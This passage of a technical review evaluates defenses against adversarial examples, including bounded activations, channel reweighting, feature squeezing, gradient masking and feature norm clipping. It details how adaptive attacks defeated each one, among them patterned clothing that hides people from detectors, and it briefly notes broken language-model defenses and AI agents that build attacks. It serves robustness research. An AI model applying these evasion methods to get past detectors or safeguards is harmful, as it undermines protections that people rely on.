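Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced ReLU with a bounded version that stops rising at a cap *t*:

*f*(*x*) = 0 if *x* < 0, *x* if 0 ≤ *x* < *t*, and *t* if *x* ≥ *t*

They reasoned that a small change in the image can grow from layer to layer, and that capping the activations stops the growth. To support this, they compared two bounds on how far the output can move when the input changes by Δ*x*. With ordinary ReLU, the output moves by at most *M*‖Δ*x*‖, where *M* is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. With bounded ReLU, which caps each activation at *t*, the output moves by at most *t* times the norm of a vector of ones, whatever the weights.

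The second bound is correct but not specific to small perturbations. It limits the distance between any two outputs, including those for a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a ship. With ten classes and *t* = 1, it allows an L2 change of √10, or about 3.16. The network's last step, the softmax, already guarantees a tighter bound, because it turns class scores into probabilities, and two sets of probabilities can never be more than √2 apart.

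The effect of bounded ReLU depended on the network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a plain convolutional network attacked with white-box FGSM at an ε of 0.1 had 73.9% accuracy with ordinary ReLU and 87.7% with bounded ReLU. In a small network with a ResNet-style shortcut, bounded ReLU lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 58.5%. Zantedeschi and colleagues ran their remaining experiments on the plain network only.

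They also combined the cap with training on noisy copies of each image, and the cap mostly made the results worse. On CIFAR-10, they used five attacks to make adversarial images on a different, undefended network. Against all five, the noise-trained network was 1.7 to 4.3 points more accurate with ordinary ReLU than with bounded ReLU. On MNIST, the cap slightly increased the average perturbation needed to change an answer, from 0.440 to 0.471 of the image's norm. But it also tripled the average gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, from 0.0244 to 0.0753, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it makes the network more stable.

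Even the 14-point gain on the plain network is weak evidence, because all the white-box tests used FGSM or a variant that adds random noise first. Both attacks take a single gradient step. Since capped activations have no gradient, that step can miss perturbations that a longer search would find.

### Bounding the class scores

A later method placed the limit on the class scores at the end of the network. Training normally increases these scores without bound. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the correct and the wrong score gives a loss of 0.0067, and a gap of 10 gives 0.000045, so widening the gap always lowers the loss slightly. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) proved in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* that a network flexible enough to assign any scores to each training image reaches its minimum loss only at infinite scores. Such a network has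 no finite Lipschitz constant, because two images a finite distance apart can have scores that differ infinitely.

Passing each score through tanh, an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by a constant γ doesn't solve the problem. The values that enter the tanh can still grow, and training still rewards their growth, because tanh(2) is 0.964 and tanh(4) is 0.9993. Kanai and colleagues proved that the best inputs to the tanh are again infinite. More directly, tanh can't protect a finished network because it always rises and so keeps the scores in the same order. An attacker who changes the order before the tanh therefore changes the answer after it.

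Their replacement, the bounded logit function (BLF), rises to a peak and then falls slightly:

*g*(*z*) = 2σ(*z*) − 1 + 2*z*σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*)

The function peaks at about 1.2, when *z* ≈ 2.4, and falls back toward 1 for larger *z*. Raising the correct class's value past 2.4 therefore has no benefit in training. In the trained networks, the largest inputs did settle at about 2.4, regardless of γ.

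To test whether small values are associated with robustness, they trained many ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Adversarial accuracy was close to zero once the average norm of the scores exceeded about seven. Networks with a tanh had small scores but were still easy to fool when the inputs to the tanh were large. Any norm limit could have the same problem, since the norm may be small where it is measured only because the growth has moved one layer back.

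The next table gives adversarial accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first two attacks don't use the model's gradients. SPSA estimates a gradient from the model's outputs, and Square Attack tries random changes, using up to 5,000 queries here. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack | Standard training | Standard training, BLF | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, BLF |
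|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 0.3% | 23.4% | 56.6% | 58.7% |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | 0.0% | 3.8% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 46.2% |

Without adversarial training, the BLF network kept nearly a third of its answers under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but targeted Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Successful perturbations therefore existed for every image, and the gradient-free attacks were too weak to find them all. Researchers often take resistance to such attacks as a sign that a defense does more than hide its gradients, but this result doesn't support that conclusion here. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.15, some of the benefit did survive the targeted attack, with accuracy rising from 44.2% to 57.0% on a small network and from 27.7% to 38.6% on a larger one.

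With adversarial training, the BLF raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.9 points under untargeted Auto-PGD and by 0.1 under the targeted version. The 0.1-point gain is indistinguishable from zero, especially as Kanai and colleagues chose the best γ for each attack and trained each network only once. On a wider network, the BLF lowered accuracy by 0.6 points under the targeted attack. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, reached 49.9% on ResNet-18 without a bounded function.

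In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the BLF cut the average L∞ operator norm of the convolutional layers from 17.1 to 4.4. This norm limits how much a layer can amplify the largest change in its input, so the drop makes the unchanged accuracy under targeted attack more surprising. The scores that separate the classes had probably shrunk along with the perturbation's effect on them.

### What faint perturbations do to the channels

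Two 2021 papers examined how whole-image attacks affect a network's activations before proposing a defense. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues averaged each of the 512 channels near the end of a ResNet-18 over all positions, and compared the averages for clean images and images attacked with PGD-20. In a normally trained network, the averages were generally higher for attacked images. A faint perturbation can therefore raise activation magnitudes even though no single position stands out.

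They also counted how often each channel was active, with an average above 1% of the largest channel's. Attacked images activated the channels more evenly. Channels that clean images of a class rarely activated became active often, and those that clean images frequently activated became active less often. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-152 on 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs.

Adversarial training removed most of the first effect by lowering the activations on attacked images. It only partly removed the second, because roughly 150 rarely used channels still responded to the attack. PGD-20 still reduced the adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.3% to 46.5%, although its activations were hardly larger on attacked images than on clean ones. This counts heavily against a limit on magnitude, since there was little excess for it to remove.

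Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, studied which channels the attack activates. They sorted the channels by the weight the final classifier gives them for the correct class. Channels with a negative weight count against that class, and in a normally trained network the attack mostly amplified these. After adversarial training, about 150 of them were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones.

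Results also differed widely between classes. Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained network recognized 69.0% of automobiles and 16.7% of cats. For automobiles, but not for cats, the most active channels were also the ones that supported the class most.

### Reweighting channels

Both papers propose multiplying each channel by a factor that depends on how much the channel matters for the class the image seems to show. Suppose a dog channel has an average of 4 and a toaster channel an average of 3. An L2 limit of 4 gives (3.2, 2.4), which leaves the ratio at 4 to 3. Reweighting with factors of 1 and 0.2 gives (4, 0.6). Reweighting can correct a change of direction, which a norm limit cannot, and it acts on short vectors as well as long ones. However, it sets no upper limit on the norm, and it requires a choice of which class to favor.

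Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), the method of Bai and colleagues, gets its channel weights from a small extra classifier attached to a hidden layer. The classifier averages each channel over all positions and has one weight for each combination of channel and class. During training, CAS multiplies each channel by its weight for the true class. The true class is unknown at test time, so CAS uses the weights for the class that the extra classifier predicts. If an attacker fools that classifier, CAS will promote the wrong class's channels.

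Channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS) tries to reduce this weakness by considering the two classes with the highest scores, because the second class is often right when the first is wrong. Under PGD-20, the correct class was among an adversarially trained network's top two for 71.7% of images but came first for only 46.6%. In CIFS, a small probe network first makes a rough prediction. CIFS then calculates how much the sum of the top two scores would change if every value in a channel rose slightly, and turns these sensitivities into positive factors that add up to 1.

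When Yan and colleagues attacked only the probes and CIFS used a single guess, every image that fooled the probes also fooled the whole network, and both had 47.2% accuracy. With two guesses, the probes had 48.7% accuracy and the network had 55.0%. Attacking the probes and the final output together lowered the network's accuracy to 51.2%.

### Results with adversarial training, and what was left under AutoAttack

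The robustness tests of CAS and CIFS used adversarially trained networks, so they measure what reweighting adds to adversarial training, not whether reweighting could replace it. On CIFAR-10, CAS raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.5% to 48.9% and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.8%. When Bai and colleagues kept the extra classifier but removed the reweighting, accuracy under PGD-20 was 44.2%, so the gain under that attack came from the reweighting.

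Some gains were far larger. Combined with TRADES, CAS raised accuracy by 16 points under the C&W attack, which directly maximizes the gap between the score of a wrong class and that of the correct class. Under NAttack, which only queries the model, CAS raised the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network from 45.1% to 83.3%. Bai and colleagues explained that CAS widens the gaps between classes, which makes attacks on those gaps less likely to work.

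AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, found many of the perturbations that the earlier attacks had missed. It includes two versions of Auto-PGD, and an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The table shows how many points CAS added at the checkpoint where each ResNet-18 did best. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images.

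| Training method | Gain under PGD-20 | Gain under C&W | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2.4 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| TRADES | 4.2 | 17.3 | 0.1 |
| MART | 3.3 | 19.6 | 1.4 |

At the last checkpoint, the gains under AutoAttack were 2.8, 0.9 and 0.9 points. Bai and colleagues take the remaining improvement as proof that CAS's benefit is real and does not come from obstructed gradients. But the drop from 17.3 points to 0.1 suggests that, at least for TRADES, nearly all of the benefit came from attacks that failed because of obstructed gradients or a similar problem.

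When Bai and colleagues attacked CAS, they targeted the final output and the extra classifier together, with the same relative weight as in training. Yan and colleagues then let the attacker choose the weight or ignore the final output altogether. Their version of the network had two CAS modules.

| What PGD-20 attacked | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.5% |
| Final output and modules, modules weighted 2 to 1 | 49.8% |
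| Both modules only | 47.1% |
| First module only | 45.3% |

Accuracy in the first row is higher than the network's 86.7% on clean images, and an attack that improves accuracy is following a useless gradient. Accuracy in the last row is below the 46.6% that the same network reached without CAS, so CAS gave no benefit against an attacker who knew what to target. Under 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 1.5 points lower with CAS than without it.

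### CIFS and early stopping

CIFS held up better against the same range of attacks. At the end of training, it raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 4.0 points for a ResNet-18 and 4.4 points for WRN-28-10, a wider network. But adversarial accuracy on new images usually peaks partway through adversarial training, then declines as the network overfits its training images. A developer can avoid much of this loss by keeping the best checkpoint. The next table compares the networks under PGD-100 at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

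| Network | Last epoch, without CIFS | Last epoch, with CIFS | Best epoch, without CIFS | Best epoch, with CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.7% | 48.7% | 49.5% | 49.8% |
| WRN-28-10 | 47.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% | 52.0% |

At the best epoch, CIFS improved ResNet-18 by only 0.3 points and made the wider network 2.2 points worse. Yan and colleagues suggest that suppressing channels reduces the network's capacity. So CIFS mainly prevents the decline late in training, which is useful, but stopping earlier would also prevent it. They argue that comparing networks at the end of training is reasonable because overfitting is a problem, and the comparison is reasonable for a developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs.

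The benefit also depended on the training method. CIFS raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 45.4% to 49.5% with friendly adversarial training, which gradually makes the attacked images harder, but lowered it from 48.8% to 43.7% with TRADES.

Yan and colleagues also ran a reduced AutoAttack, with one version of Auto-PGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 scored 44.0% without either method, 42.7% with CAS and 46.2% with CIFS. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the differences are only moderately reliable. The order was the same for WRN-28-10 (47.2%, 46.6% and 49.8%) and for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers. All these tests used models from the last epoch, where CIFS has its largest advantage.

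### Attacks that aim at hidden features

The attack that defeated CAS targeted the classifier that CAS applies to its hidden features. Other networks don't have such a classifier, but an attacker can add one. *LAFEAT*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, trains a small classifier on each hidden block of a defended network while leaving the network itself unchanged. Its attack then alters the image to increase the errors of one of these classifiers and of the network's final output at the same time. Once the hidden classifier is wrong, the attack concentrates on the final output.

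They first attacked only one hidden block in each of seven published defenses that had reported high accuracy under PGD. The altered images also made the networks' final outputs wrong. For most networks, the next-to-last block was the most useful target. The full attack was stronger than AutoAttack across a wide range of defenses.

The seven defenses don't include CAS or CIFS, but the attack on the first CAS module used the same principle, with similar success. Against a norm limit, an attacker can target the features just before or just after the limit, as well as the final output. If clipping makes the final output's gradient small or misleading, an attack on an earlier layer's unclipped features doesn't have to pass through the clipping step.

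### Shifted statistics and single activations

Work since 2021 has moved further from upper limits. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) proposes scaling individual activations, on the grounds that a single factor for a whole channel is too coarse.

The shifts in channel means and standard deviations that Wang, Zhou and colleagues described in 2025 can be upward or downward, and an upper limit can correct only upward shifts. Take a channel with 49 positions, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, whose grid has a length of 9.9. If an attack raises the mean to 1.2, the length becomes 10.9, and a limit of 9.9 brings the mean back to about 1.09. If the attack lowers the mean to 0.8, the length falls to 9.0 and the limit has no effect. Bai and colleagues had observed both kinds of change in attacked images, which weakened the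 channels that a class normally uses and activated others.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues instead use random draws, which can correct shifts in both directions. But randomness makes a defense look stronger than it is unless the attacker averages over many draws. For example, stochastic activation pruning is an earlier defense that keeps activations at random, favoring the larger ones. In Bai and colleagues' tests, it had 46.4% accuracy under ordinary PGD-20 and 20.0% under an attack that averaged the gradient over the random choices.

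### Vision transformers and language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks on small images. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have capped the norm of internal activations in a vision transformer or a language model and tested the capped model against adaptive attacks.

Limiting the norm may be less effective in transformers, which typically normalize each feature vector before every major processing step. Normalization gives all vectors about the same length before learned scaling factors apply, so shortening a vector just beforehand would leave the step's output almost unchanged. An attacker can also ignore length entirely, as the attack on Qwen3-VL did.

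## How input squeezing fared against adaptive attacks

Researchers have attacked pixel squeezing since 2017, so it has a longer record of adaptive tests than norm limits do. The detector built by Xu and colleagues caught most attacks by people who did not know about it, but it failed against attackers who did, and even against some who ignored it and made stronger perturbations. A norm limit is a similar operation inside the network, so this record is relevant to it, though only by analogy.

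### Rounding and smoothing against an unaware attacker

To reduce a pixel to *i* bits, Xu and colleagues scale it to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 2^*i* − 1, round to a whole number and divide by 2^*i* − 1. With 3 bits, 0.45 becomes 3.15, then 3, then about 0.43. Their median filter mostly uses a 2-by-2-pixel window. For color images, they added a filter that averages similar-looking areas from different parts of the picture.

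*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reported that a 2 by 2 median filter cut the success rate of targeted C&W attacks from nearly 100% to below 6%. The filter worked partly because C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the model, so removing even some of that change can make the attack fail. The paper left attacks that adapt to the filter for future research.

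The full detector, which compares predictions before and after squeezing, also did well.

| Dataset | Threshold (scale 0 to 2) | Successful attacks detected | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These detection rates pool nine to eleven attacks per dataset, and the detector did much worse against the simplest ones. On CIFAR-10 it caught 20.8% of successful FGSM images and 55.0% of those from the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. BIM fooled the undefended network on 92% of images while changing each pixel by at most about 2/255. Roughly 41% of images were therefore misclassified and undetected, even though the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The pooled rates hide this weakness, which a real attacker could exploit by choosing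 BIM.

### The first adaptive attack

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the squeezers one at a time and then together, with full knowledge of each. Their optimizer searched for a change with a small L2 norm that makes the network err.

Rounding gives the optimizer no gradient, so the attack ran the optimizer on the network without rounding. After every step, it checked whether the rounded version of the current image also fooled the network. It repeated this from several random starting points and kept the smallest change that still worked after rounding. The median filter could be built into the network, so the attack optimized through it directly.

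Against the combined detector, the optimizer followed gradients from the original and smoothed images. It used the rounded image only to check that the final score stayed below a threshold of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on every image tested in both datasets. The table shows the average L2 size of the change.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
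| Median filter (3 by 3 on MNIST, 2 by 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filters added no protection. Rounding forced the attacker to make larger changes, but some of that difference may come from the attacker's crude search. On CIFAR-10, beating the whole detector took a smaller change than beating rounding alone. The figure for rounding can't be the true minimum, because an image that passes the detector must get similar predictions before and after rounding, so it will usually fool the rounded network too. The figures are best read as upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

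On average, the detector also scored the attacked CIFAR-10 images as less suspicious than the clean originals (0.168 versus 0.225).

### The reply from the designers

Xu and colleagues reran the attack on their own MNIST network with their much stricter threshold of 0.0029. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images. Targeted attacks succeeded on 44% when the target was the next digit (a 3 read as a 4) and on 24% when it was the least likely digit.

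They also objected that the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. In the images from successful untargeted attacks, the largest pixel change averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some digits were hard to recognize. When they clipped every change to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for the other two.

The objection is fair, but the clipping experiment doesn't measure what an attacker could do within the limit. Suppose the attack raises a pixel from 0 to 0.6, which rounds to 1. Clipping the change to 0.3 afterwards makes the pixel round to 0 again, so the change has no effect. An attacker who knew about the limit would focus on pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, because only those can cross the rounding cutoff with a change of 0.3.

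Handwritten digits have few pixels near a rounding boundary, so rounding may offer real protection there. But with the 5-bit rounding that Xu and colleagues used for color images, every pixel lies within about 0.016 (4/255) of a boundary.

Their other response was to randomize the rounding cutoff, drawing it from a bell curve around 0.5. The last column below shows the results for an attacker who prepared for this by optimizing against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. None of these attacks had a limit on pixel changes.

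| Attack on MNIST | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next digit | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely digit | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Preparing for just three cutoffs recovered much of the lost ground, at the cost of larger and more visible changes.

### Stronger perturbations, without adapting

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) used a simpler method. They optimized their attacks against the network without its squeezers and increased the attack strength. The C&W attack lets the attacker require the wrong class to beat every other class by a set margin. Xu and colleagues had used a margin of 10.

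A two-class example, which assumes that squeezing halves the margin, shows why this setting matters. With a margin of 10, the wrong class has a probability of 0.99995 before squeezing and 0.9933 after. The resulting score of 0.013 is high enough for the MNIST detector to flag the input. With a margin of 20, the score is only 0.00009.

On MNIST, untargeted C&W evaded the detector on 0% of images at a margin of 10, 64% at 30 and 87% at 40. On CIFAR-10, its evasion rate rose from 32% at a margin of 10 to 100% at 70. EAD, a variant of C&W that also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes, evaded the detector on 95% of MNIST images at a margin of 30.

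The objection about unlimited changes still applies to the MNIST results, where EAD changed at least one pixel almost completely in a typical image. It applies less to CIFAR-10, where BIM evaded the detector on every image and the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.07, or about 18/255. That is more than twice the usual limit of 8/255, but Sharma and Chen found little visible distortion.

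### Gradient masking

A defense masks its gradients if they give the attacker's optimizer no useful direction to follow. Harmful perturbations still exist, but the usual gradient-based search doesn't find them, so the defense looks stronger than it is. For example, if a defense rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, moving a pixel from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves the rounded value at 0. The gradient there is zero, even though moving the pixel to 0.51 would change the rounded value to 1 and so change the network's input.

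*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a way around this, called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the image through the real defense, including rounding, to get the network's output. When computing the gradient backwards, the attacker replaces the rounding step with a smooth function that resembles it. The simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged. If raising the rounded pixel would increase the network's error, the attacker raises the original pixel. The first few steps achieve nothing, but eventually the pixel crosses 0.5 and rounds up. Because the gradient is only approximate, the attack may need more steps.

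This was enough to defeat rounding and JPEG compression, two of the five image transformations that Guo and colleagues had tested as defenses on ImageNet. The best of the five had kept accuracy above 60%, but its accuracy fell to 0% once the attacker approximated the gradient and averaged over the defense's random choices.

Another defense replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone, probably because the designers had trained the network on attacks weakened by the same masking.

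Gradient masking can be detected because an attack should never do worse when it has more information or is allowed to change the input more. It is a warning sign if one gradient step beats many, if an attack without gradients beats one with them, if random guessing finds errors that the optimizer missed, or if allowing a larger change doesn't help. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed, so a failure there is also a warning sign.

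By that last test, the 68%, 44% and 24% that Xu and colleagues reported reflect the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the detector. An attacker who may change every pixel can submit a clean picture of a different digit, and about 96% of clean pictures pass. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five checks don't cover every case of masking, so passing them all is not conclusive.

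### What a convincing adaptive test requires

Tramèr and colleagues found that the original evaluations of the thirteen defenses they broke had mostly failed because the attacks were poor, even though the tools for better ones existed. They advise attacking the whole defense at once if gradients can flow through it, with as few extra terms in the objective as possible. The objective should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always brings the attacker closer to success. They also recommend trying different kinds of search and running each until more steps stop helping.

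The last point can matter a great deal. One defense, which combined several networks trained to disagree with each other, had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of 10 then cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack from three starting points reduced it further to 7%. A different search method eliminated the remaining accuracy.

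Two of the thirteen defenses changed activations inside the network, so they resemble a norm limit more than pixel squeezing does. *k*-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the image make the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. EMPIR takes a vote among three networks, two of which round their activations to 2 bits. Plain PGD on the average of the three, with an approximate gradient for the rounding, reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

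Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that an evaluation should not artificially restrict the attacker's computing budget. They broke twelve defenses for language models, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations of most of these defenses had found rates near zero.

AI agents are beginning to design adaptive attacks, a task that Tramèr and colleagues also insisted people must do by hand. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that the best AI agent of the time could break 21% of real published image defenses. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing attack methods, though they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

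Few defenses have survived adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training as one that has, but notes that it scales poorly and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

### How far the analogy reaches

Rounding and norm limits share a weakness because each removes one kind of change and lets others through. Part of the early evidence for both defenses came from attacks that nobody had optimized to avoid them. The C&W attack changed images just enough to cause an error, so squeezing could easily undo its effect. Ordinary patches produce very long feature vectors, but an attacker may succeed with shorter ones.

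Input squeezing and feature norm clipping differ most in their gradients. L2 clipping removes only the part of the gradient that would lengthen a vector, so an attacker can optimize directly through the clipping, as Yu and colleagues did with FNC. Tramèr and colleagues recommend this approach for defenses of this type, and it is a fair first test. FNC's published accuracies already come from such attacks on the defended network, so the fall from 98% detection to almost none is a poor guide to how FNC would fare. If those accuracies are too high, the likelier reason is that the attack stopped too early or tried too few objectives, as with the networks trained to disagree.

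The median filter is a better comparison for L2 clipping than rounding is, because it and clipping both have usable gradients. He and colleagues could optimize through the filter directly, and they defeated it without needing a larger change to the input. A usable gradient therefore makes a test more trustworthy without making the defense any stronger.

Caps on single activations are more like rounding, because an activation above its cap has no gradient. An evaluator should therefore approximate the gradient, for instance by ignoring the cap on the backward pass. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* cites a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner reporting that one such defense, the bounded ReLU of Zantedeschi and colleagues, is not robust.

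The two cases also differ in how an attacker can strengthen the attack. Sharma and Chen allowed larger pixel changes, which eventually spoils the image. A patch already has no limit on its pixel values, so the attacker has to enlarge it instead. A thorough test of a norm limit would increase the patch size in steps until accuracy fell close to zero. If accuracy stopped falling while the patch kept growing, the first explanation to check would be a faulty attack.

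## Independent tests of norm clipping with larger patches and printed clothing

FNC stopped helping a person detector when the attacker made the patch 1.5 times as wide and high and optimized it through the clipping layers. Patterns that covered a person's clothes defeated FNC almost completely, even when the attacker had not optimized them against it. Results on image classifiers are more mixed. In one independent test, a convolutional network with FNC classified about 60% of attacked photographs correctly, but FNC hardly helped a transformer.

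### A larger patch on a person detector

Zhang and colleagues chose FNC for a test of patch size because its rule does not depend on the size of the patch. They added it to Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. They used photographs of people from the Inria dataset. The attack, AdvPatch, optimizes one pattern to lower the highest detection score in each image, so a successful patch makes the detector miss people rather than mislabel them.

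The test with larger patches compared a random pattern, a non-adaptive patch optimized on the undefended detector, and an adaptive patch optimized on the detector with FNC. At the usual size, the detector with FNC kept an AP above 53% against all three, while the undefended detector had 37.3%. As the patches grew, AP stayed above 60% against the non-adaptive ones but dropped quickly against the adaptive ones. At 1.5 times the usual width and height, the two detectors did not differ significantly when each faced the patch optimized on it.

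The drop can't be due to the larger patch hiding more of the person, because a non-adaptive patch of the same size hides just as much. However, if a person's bounding box is three times as high as it is wide, the enlarged patch covers 30% of the box and is almost as wide as it, while the usual patch covers about 13%.

Zhang and colleagues kept the pattern at 300 by 300 pixels for every patch size, so that the attacker always had the same number of values to optimize. This only partly isolates the effect of area, because a larger patch also keeps more of the pattern's detail in the photograph. When the box has a diagonal of 300 pixels, the usual patch shrinks to 60 by 60 pixels and the enlarged one to 90 by 90. Some of the attacker's gain may come from the extra detail.

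FNC was already much less effective on this detector than on classifiers before the patch was enlarged. Li, Zhu and colleagues report in *PBCAT* the same two figures for the usual patch, and add the AP on clean photographs, which was 96.2% without FNC and 96.8% with it. FNC reduced the drop in AP caused by the patch from 58.9 points to 43.8, or by about a quarter, without lowering AP on clean photographs. In its designers' tests on ResNet-50, FNC reduced the drop in accuracy caused by a 5% patch by about four-fifths. The comparison is rough because AP and accuracy are different measures, but the gap is large.

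### Patterns that cover the clothes

Few attackers could carry a board as wide as their body without attracting attention, whereas clothes cover a large area naturally. Zhang and colleagues therefore rendered a three-dimensional model of a person in a patterned shirt and trousers in front of photographed scenes. They optimized the pattern on 376 backgrounds, without requiring it to look natural, and measured AP on 130 others.

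Zhang and colleagues optimized a pattern on the undefended detector and tested it against nine defenses. It reduced AP to 5.32% or less for seven of them. AP stayed higher with FNC and adversarial training, so they also optimized a pattern against each of these two defenses. The adversarially trained detector had been trained on faint perturbations of the whole image, limited to 4/255.

| Faster R-CNN with | AP, random pattern | AP, pattern made for the undefended detector | AP, pattern made for this detector |
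|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 88.52% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| FNC | 89.05% | 7.59% | 0.91% |
| APE | 88.31% | 0.05% | Not run |
| Adversarial training | 93.72% | 62.65% | 5.97% |

Against the pattern made for the undefended detector, FNC recovered less than 8 of the 88 points lost to the attack. APE, which clips first-layer outliers only in suspicious regions, recovered almost nothing. Either its search for those regions fails when the pattern has no clear edge within the garment, or the pattern produces too few first-layer outliers, but the experiment doesn't show which.

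The third column makes adversarial training look more effective than it is. Adversarial training changes a detector's weights, so a pattern made for the undefended detector targets a substantially different network. FNC leaves most of the network unchanged, so such a pattern is already close to one made for FNC. When the attacker optimized against each defended detector, adversarial training kept about 6% and FNC about 1%, both too low to be useful in practice.

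The outcome was similar on FCOS, a detector that predicts boxes from each position of the feature map without proposing regions first. With FNC, AP fell from 74.40% with a random pattern to 0.15% with an adaptive one. With adversarial training, it fell from 91.56% to 5.24%. FNC helped with the random pattern, raising AP from 63.67% for the undefended FCOS to 74.40%.

### Adaptation and coverage

Keeping the use of FNC secret would give real protection against the enlarged patch but almost none against the clothing. With the enlarged patch, AP stays above 60% if the attacker has not optimized against FNC, but the benefit disappears if they have. The clothing covers enough of the wearer to defeat FNC even without that optimization, which only lowers AP from 7.59% to 0.91%.

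The two experiments differed in more than coverage. The patches were flat squares on real photographs, while the clothes were three-dimensional renderings whose patterns were optimized with a different procedure. These differences may explain some of the drop in AP from above 60% to 7.59%. Hiding the body does not explain the drop, since AP was still 89.05% with a random pattern on the same clothes.

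Faster R-CNN classifies each proposed region from the features inside it, which may explain why FNC helps it little against patterned clothing. The attacker influences most of the features on a person wearing such clothes, so even after FNC makes the norms more equal, few unaffected features remain to outweigh the others. Another possible cause is that a pattern over a large area raises the mean norm, and with it FNC's limit. This may be a weaker explanation, because the limit depends on the whole feature map. A person may fill only a tenth of a photograph, in which case the mean would rise only moderately. Zhang and colleagues did not measure feature norms, so neither explanation has a direct test.

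### Printed outfits

For the physical trials, Zhang and colleagues had four patterns printed on fabric and made into shirts and trousers. Three patterns each targeted one detector (undefended, adversarially trained or with FNC), and the fourth targeted all three together. Two actors between 178 and 188 cm tall turned in circles four meters from a camera, and the researchers sampled frames from the videos at regular intervals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Faster R-CNN, so lower figures are better for the defender.

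| Pattern made for | No defense | FNC | APE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 96.09% | 95.31% | 92.19% | 5.47% |
| Detector with FNC | 78.12% | 99.22% | 75.00% | 7.81% |
| Adversarially trained detector | 67.97% | 46.88% | 65.62% | 76.56% |
| All three together | 96.09% | 98.44% | 94.53% | 64.84% |

Three of the four outfits hid the wearer from the detector with FNC in more than 95% of frames. All the rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per outfit. If so, the difference between 96.09% and 95.31% in the first row is a single frame. Frames of one person turning around are also far from independent, so small differences in this table are not meaningful.

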